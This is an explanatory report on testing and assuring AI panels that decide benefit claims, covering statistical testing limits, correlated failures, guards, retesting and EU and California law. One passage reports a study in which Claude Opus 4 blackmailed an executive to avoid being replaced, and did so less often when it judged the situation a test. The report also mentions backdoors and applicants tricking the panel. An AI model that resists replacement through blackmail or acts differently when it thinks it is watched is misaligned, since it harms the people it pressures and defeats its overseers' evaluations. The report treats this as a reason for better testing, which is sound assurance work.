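The rule assumes that the test claims are a random sample of the claims the agency will receive, and that each test is a separate chance to fail. Suppose the agency creates 30,000 test claims by rewording 300 real ones 100 times each. If the rewording never affects the result, the agency has run only 300 separate tests, and the limit is 1% instead of 0.01%. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby add that the test conditions must match real use and that the answer key must be correct. They say typical benchmark tests of AI systems do not meet the standard.

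The limit does not cover attacks, because attackers choose their claims deliberately and may use a phrase that random tests almost never include. Evidence about attacks has to come from people who tried to break the system, and how much it proves depends on their skill, access and time.

A random sample also contains few people from small groups. If a group files 1% of all claims, 30,000 tests include about 300 of its claims. The limit for that group is about 1%, a hundred times weaker than the limit for all claimants. The agency could test more of the group's claims, but the group files only 1,000 a year, so it would take 30 years to collect enough for a limit of one in 10,000.

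The rule fails completely if a system behaves differently when it recognizes a test. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, and asked it to consider first whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was a test, and in 55.1% of those where it wrote that the situation was real. Whatever made the model suspicious in some runs may also have made blackmail less likely, so the gap does not prove that suspicion alone changed its behaviour. Blackmail is also very different from judging benefit claims. Still, the agency should hide some test claims among its ordinary work, as a bias auditor can, and check whether the error rate is the same as in open tests.

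### Why testing cannot establish very high reliability

Aircraft software may have to be so reliable that it fails on no more than one ten-hour flight in a billion. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, gives the expected time to see such a system fail once. It is more than 1.1 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

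Having several programs vote does not avoid the problem, because somebody still has to measure how often they fail together. Suppose three programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two would fail together about three times in 10 billion hours. If two actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a hundred years of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. Engineers who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the rate of joint failure by a factor of more than 300.

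The benefits agency does not need that level of reliability, but it could make the same mistake. Suppose each of its three systems wrongly labels one claim in 1,000 as fraud. If the failures were independent, a majority would wrongly label about three claims in a million. Seeing no joint failures in 3,000 tests supports an upper limit of only one in 1,000 on the joint failure rate.

A supplier's good record does little to close the gap. If its last ten systems all met their targets and the agency knows nothing else about the supplier, Littlewood and Strigini give the next system an 11/12 chance, or 92%, of meeting its target. A clean test raises confidence further, but not dramatically.

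Littlewood and Strigini revisited their earlier argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found that it still held. They denied having set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000, on the reliability anyone can demonstrate, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but more of the remaining doubt was now about the test equipment and the answer key. The agency is in a similar position, since running claims through a panel is much easier than working out the right decisions.

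### What to add when the system is an AI

Aircraft engineers study how a system works as well as testing it. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if engineers have good reason to be 95% confident that a system has no faults, then n hours without failure make another 10n hours without failure likely. The engineers can therefore start with a few aircraft and use each year's experience to justify wider use the next year. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone understands machine-learning systems well enough to start with that much confidence.

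They therefore recommend relying on the AI as little as possible and building protection around it. Developers first list the hazards, meaning the ways the whole service could cause harm, and set a requirement for preventing or limiting each one. They then write an *assurance case*, a structured argument that connects every safety claim to its evidence. They also add *guards*, simpler programs that check the AI's output before it takes effect.

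Bloomfield and Rushby suggest, for example, running a decision again with the person's race or gender changed and comparing the results. At the agency, this would apply the matched-case test to live claims. The system could also be required to report what change would have reversed a refusal, such as a lower income. A guard would block the refusal if that change were legally irrelevant. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that such explanations can be manipulated, so this check should not be used alone.

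A guard is only as reliable as the information it receives, which may come from an AI system that misread a document. Bloomfield and Rushby think having different AI systems check one another provides only weak assurance. They are also cautious about human reviewers, who tend either to ignore an automated system or to trust it completely.

After launch, the agency should track *safety performance indicators*, which are early signs that an assumption is failing. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is a self-driving car that should stay a metre away from pedestrians. If the car often comes closer, its owner should investigate before it hits someone. The agency could track how often reviewers overturn a proposed refusal and how often each guard intervenes.

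Bloomfield and Rushby still accept that properly randomized tests could be enough for some systems with one specific job and moderate risks. They include systems that assess loan and job applications in this broad category. But the agency would have to justify every assumption behind the tests.

### Why two weak pieces of evidence may be no better than one

Suppose testing leaves a 5% doubt about a claim and a separate analysis of the program leaves 10%. If the two are independent, the remaining doubt is 0.5% (0.05 × 0.10), so confidence is 99.5%. But assessors may be only 90% confident that they are independent. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) then multiplies 99.5% by 90% to get about 89.5%, which is less than the 95% from the tests alone. This calculation gives no credit for either piece of evidence if independence fails. A less severe approach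 would keep the 95% from the tests, but the analysis would then add nothing in the worst case.

The uncertainty is greater when both pieces of evidence are weak. Two pieces that each give 49% confidence would give 74% together if they were independent. The true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%, depending on how much they overlap.

Bloomfield and Littlewood show what happens when the overlap is in the assumptions. Let α be the doubt that remains even if the assumptions are true, and r the chance that the assumptions behind both pieces are false. Under some cautious simplifications, the total doubt is at most

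α(1 − r) + r

Suppose α is 10% and each piece has a 10% chance of resting on a false assumption. One piece alone leaves a doubt of 19%. Adding the second piece reduces the doubt to 14.5% if both assumptions are false 5% of the time, and to 10.9% if both are false 1% of the time. If the assumptions are always false together, r is 10% and the doubt stays at 19%.

At the benefits agency, the tests often share the assumption that the answer key is correct. The same lawyer may have decided the claims used in both the accuracy test and the outcome test for bias. If that lawyer misapplied the rule on irregular wages, a system that misapplies the rule in the same way will pass both.

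More tests of the same kind would not help. In Bloomfield and Littlewood's example, 4,603 clean tests leave a 1% doubt, and a 1% chance that the tests were unrepresentative roughly doubles that doubt. Further tests would not reduce that second 1%. The agency would gain more by having another lawyer work out the answers separately, or by adding matched cases, which need no answer key.

### When to repeat the tests

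Clean results apply to the versions the agency tested, the kinds of claims it used and the law at the time. A supplier that runs a model on its own computers can change it without the agency installing anything. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, about what guessing would achieve. GPT-3.5 improved on the same test.

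The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, partly because the June version added formatting marks around its code. These models are old, but a similar change could still disrupt a panel if a model judged every claim as well as before but gave its answers in a form the voting program couldn't read.

The agency can check for unannounced changes by running the same 300 claims every week. If an update changes 1% of decisions, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the 300 will change. As with matched cases, it first needs some repeat runs to learn how often decisions change by chance. These events call for more than the weekly check:

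| What happens | What the old results no longer show | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A provider changes its model, or the agency changes its instructions | How accurate and fair that system is, and how often it fails with the others | Accuracy, bias, security and joint-failure tests, before the new version decides claims |
| Two panel members move to the same base model | How often they fail together, and whether attacks transfer between them | Joint-failure tests on ordinary and altered claims |
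| Different people start to apply | The overall error rate | Accuracy and bias tests on a random sample of recent claims, with extra claims from growing groups |
| The law changes | Whether the specification and answer key are correct | Tests with a revised key, including claims just above and below each new limit |
| Someone reports a flaw in a related system elsewhere | Whether the panel resists that flaw | An immediate test on every member, then a search of past decisions |

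A change in who applies can increase errors even if the systems stay the same. If the share of claims from second-language writers, which the systems get wrong more often, rose from 20% to 40%, a single system's error rate would rise from 5% to 7.5%. The majority panel's mistakes would nearly double, from 1,363 a year to about 2,540.

A repair can introduce a new fault, so after each one the agency should test again and restart its count of clean tests from zero. Fixing faults also brings diminishing returns. In data that Littlewood and Strigini give for a military-style command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

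### What the law requires in late 2026

The EU's AI Act classes many systems that decide eligibility for public benefits, screen job applicants or assess credit as high-risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article sets no minimum accuracy. The article also requires protection, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and inputs designed to mislead a model.

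Article 15 allows providers to achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. A panel is therefore one way to help meet the robustness requirement, but it is not mandatory. The article also does not require a backup to have a different design, so a second copy of the same model could count as redundancy while sharing all its flaws.

These duties do not apply yet because a 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed above, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research-service summary updated in October 2026. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. Systems that follow the official standards are legally presumed to comply, but by October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared. In *A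 Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the law professor Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that they mainly bought time.

California has had rules on automated decisions in employment since October 1, 2025. They cover hiring tools, as New York City's Local Law 144 does, but unlike that law they do not require a bias audit. When someone brings a discrimination claim, the rules make it relevant whether the employer tested for bias, the quality, scope and date of the testing, and what the employer did about the results. An employer that relies on an old audit after its vendor has changed the model would therefore have a weaker defense. Employers must also keep records of automated decisions for four years. The rules would not cover the agency's decisions on benefits.

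### A review of the benefits agency's evidence

Suppose that the agency has tested its panel on 3,000 random past claims, with answers that two experts worked out separately. All three systems must agree, or a person decides, with the same error rates and correlation as before. The agency wants to make these claims about the panel:

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The panel and its reviewers make fewer mistakes than one system | 64 wrong decisions in 3,000, compared with 150 | Holds for the versions and kinds of claims tested |
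| The systems fail independently | All three were wrong on 38 claims, when independence predicts fewer than one | Does not hold |
| Fewer than one claim in 10,000 leads to a false fraud accusation | None in 3,000 | Not shown, since the limit is one in 1,000, or 100 a year |
| Names do not affect decisions | No clear gap in 780 matched pairs | Holds only in part, since the test would miss a two-point gap about one time in five |
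| A group that files 1% of claims is treated as well as others | No wrong refusals among 30 valid claims | Not shown, since the group's wrong-denial rate could be nearly 10% |
| Applicants cannot trick the panel | Auditors and public testers found several tricks, and none still works | Not shown for tricks that nobody has tried |
| No system contains a backdoor | Two audits found nothing | Not shown, and no test from outside could show it |
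| One corrupted system cannot get invalid claims paid | The other two would usually disagree, which sends the claim to a person | Holds in most cases, but about 24 of 200 planted claims would still get through, mainly because of reviewers' mistakes |
| The service survives the loss of any one supplier | It kept running without each model, but stopped without the cloud host that all three share | Does not hold |
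| The results will still apply next year | One supplier will replace its model in March | Does not hold without new tests |

The agency cannot resolve every doubt at once. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends weighing how likely each objection is to be right, how much it would damage the argument and how much work it would take to resolve. By that standard, the agency should address the shared cloud host first, because it already knows that a host failure stops the service and it can move one system to another host.

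To prove the claim about fraud accusations by testing would take another 27,000 clean tests and 13,500 hours of expert work. It would be cheaper to turn the pay-slip check suggested earlier into a guard that blocks any accusation the check does not support. The claim would then depend mostly on a short program that engineers can check line by line, and on whether the pay-slip figures reached it correctly.
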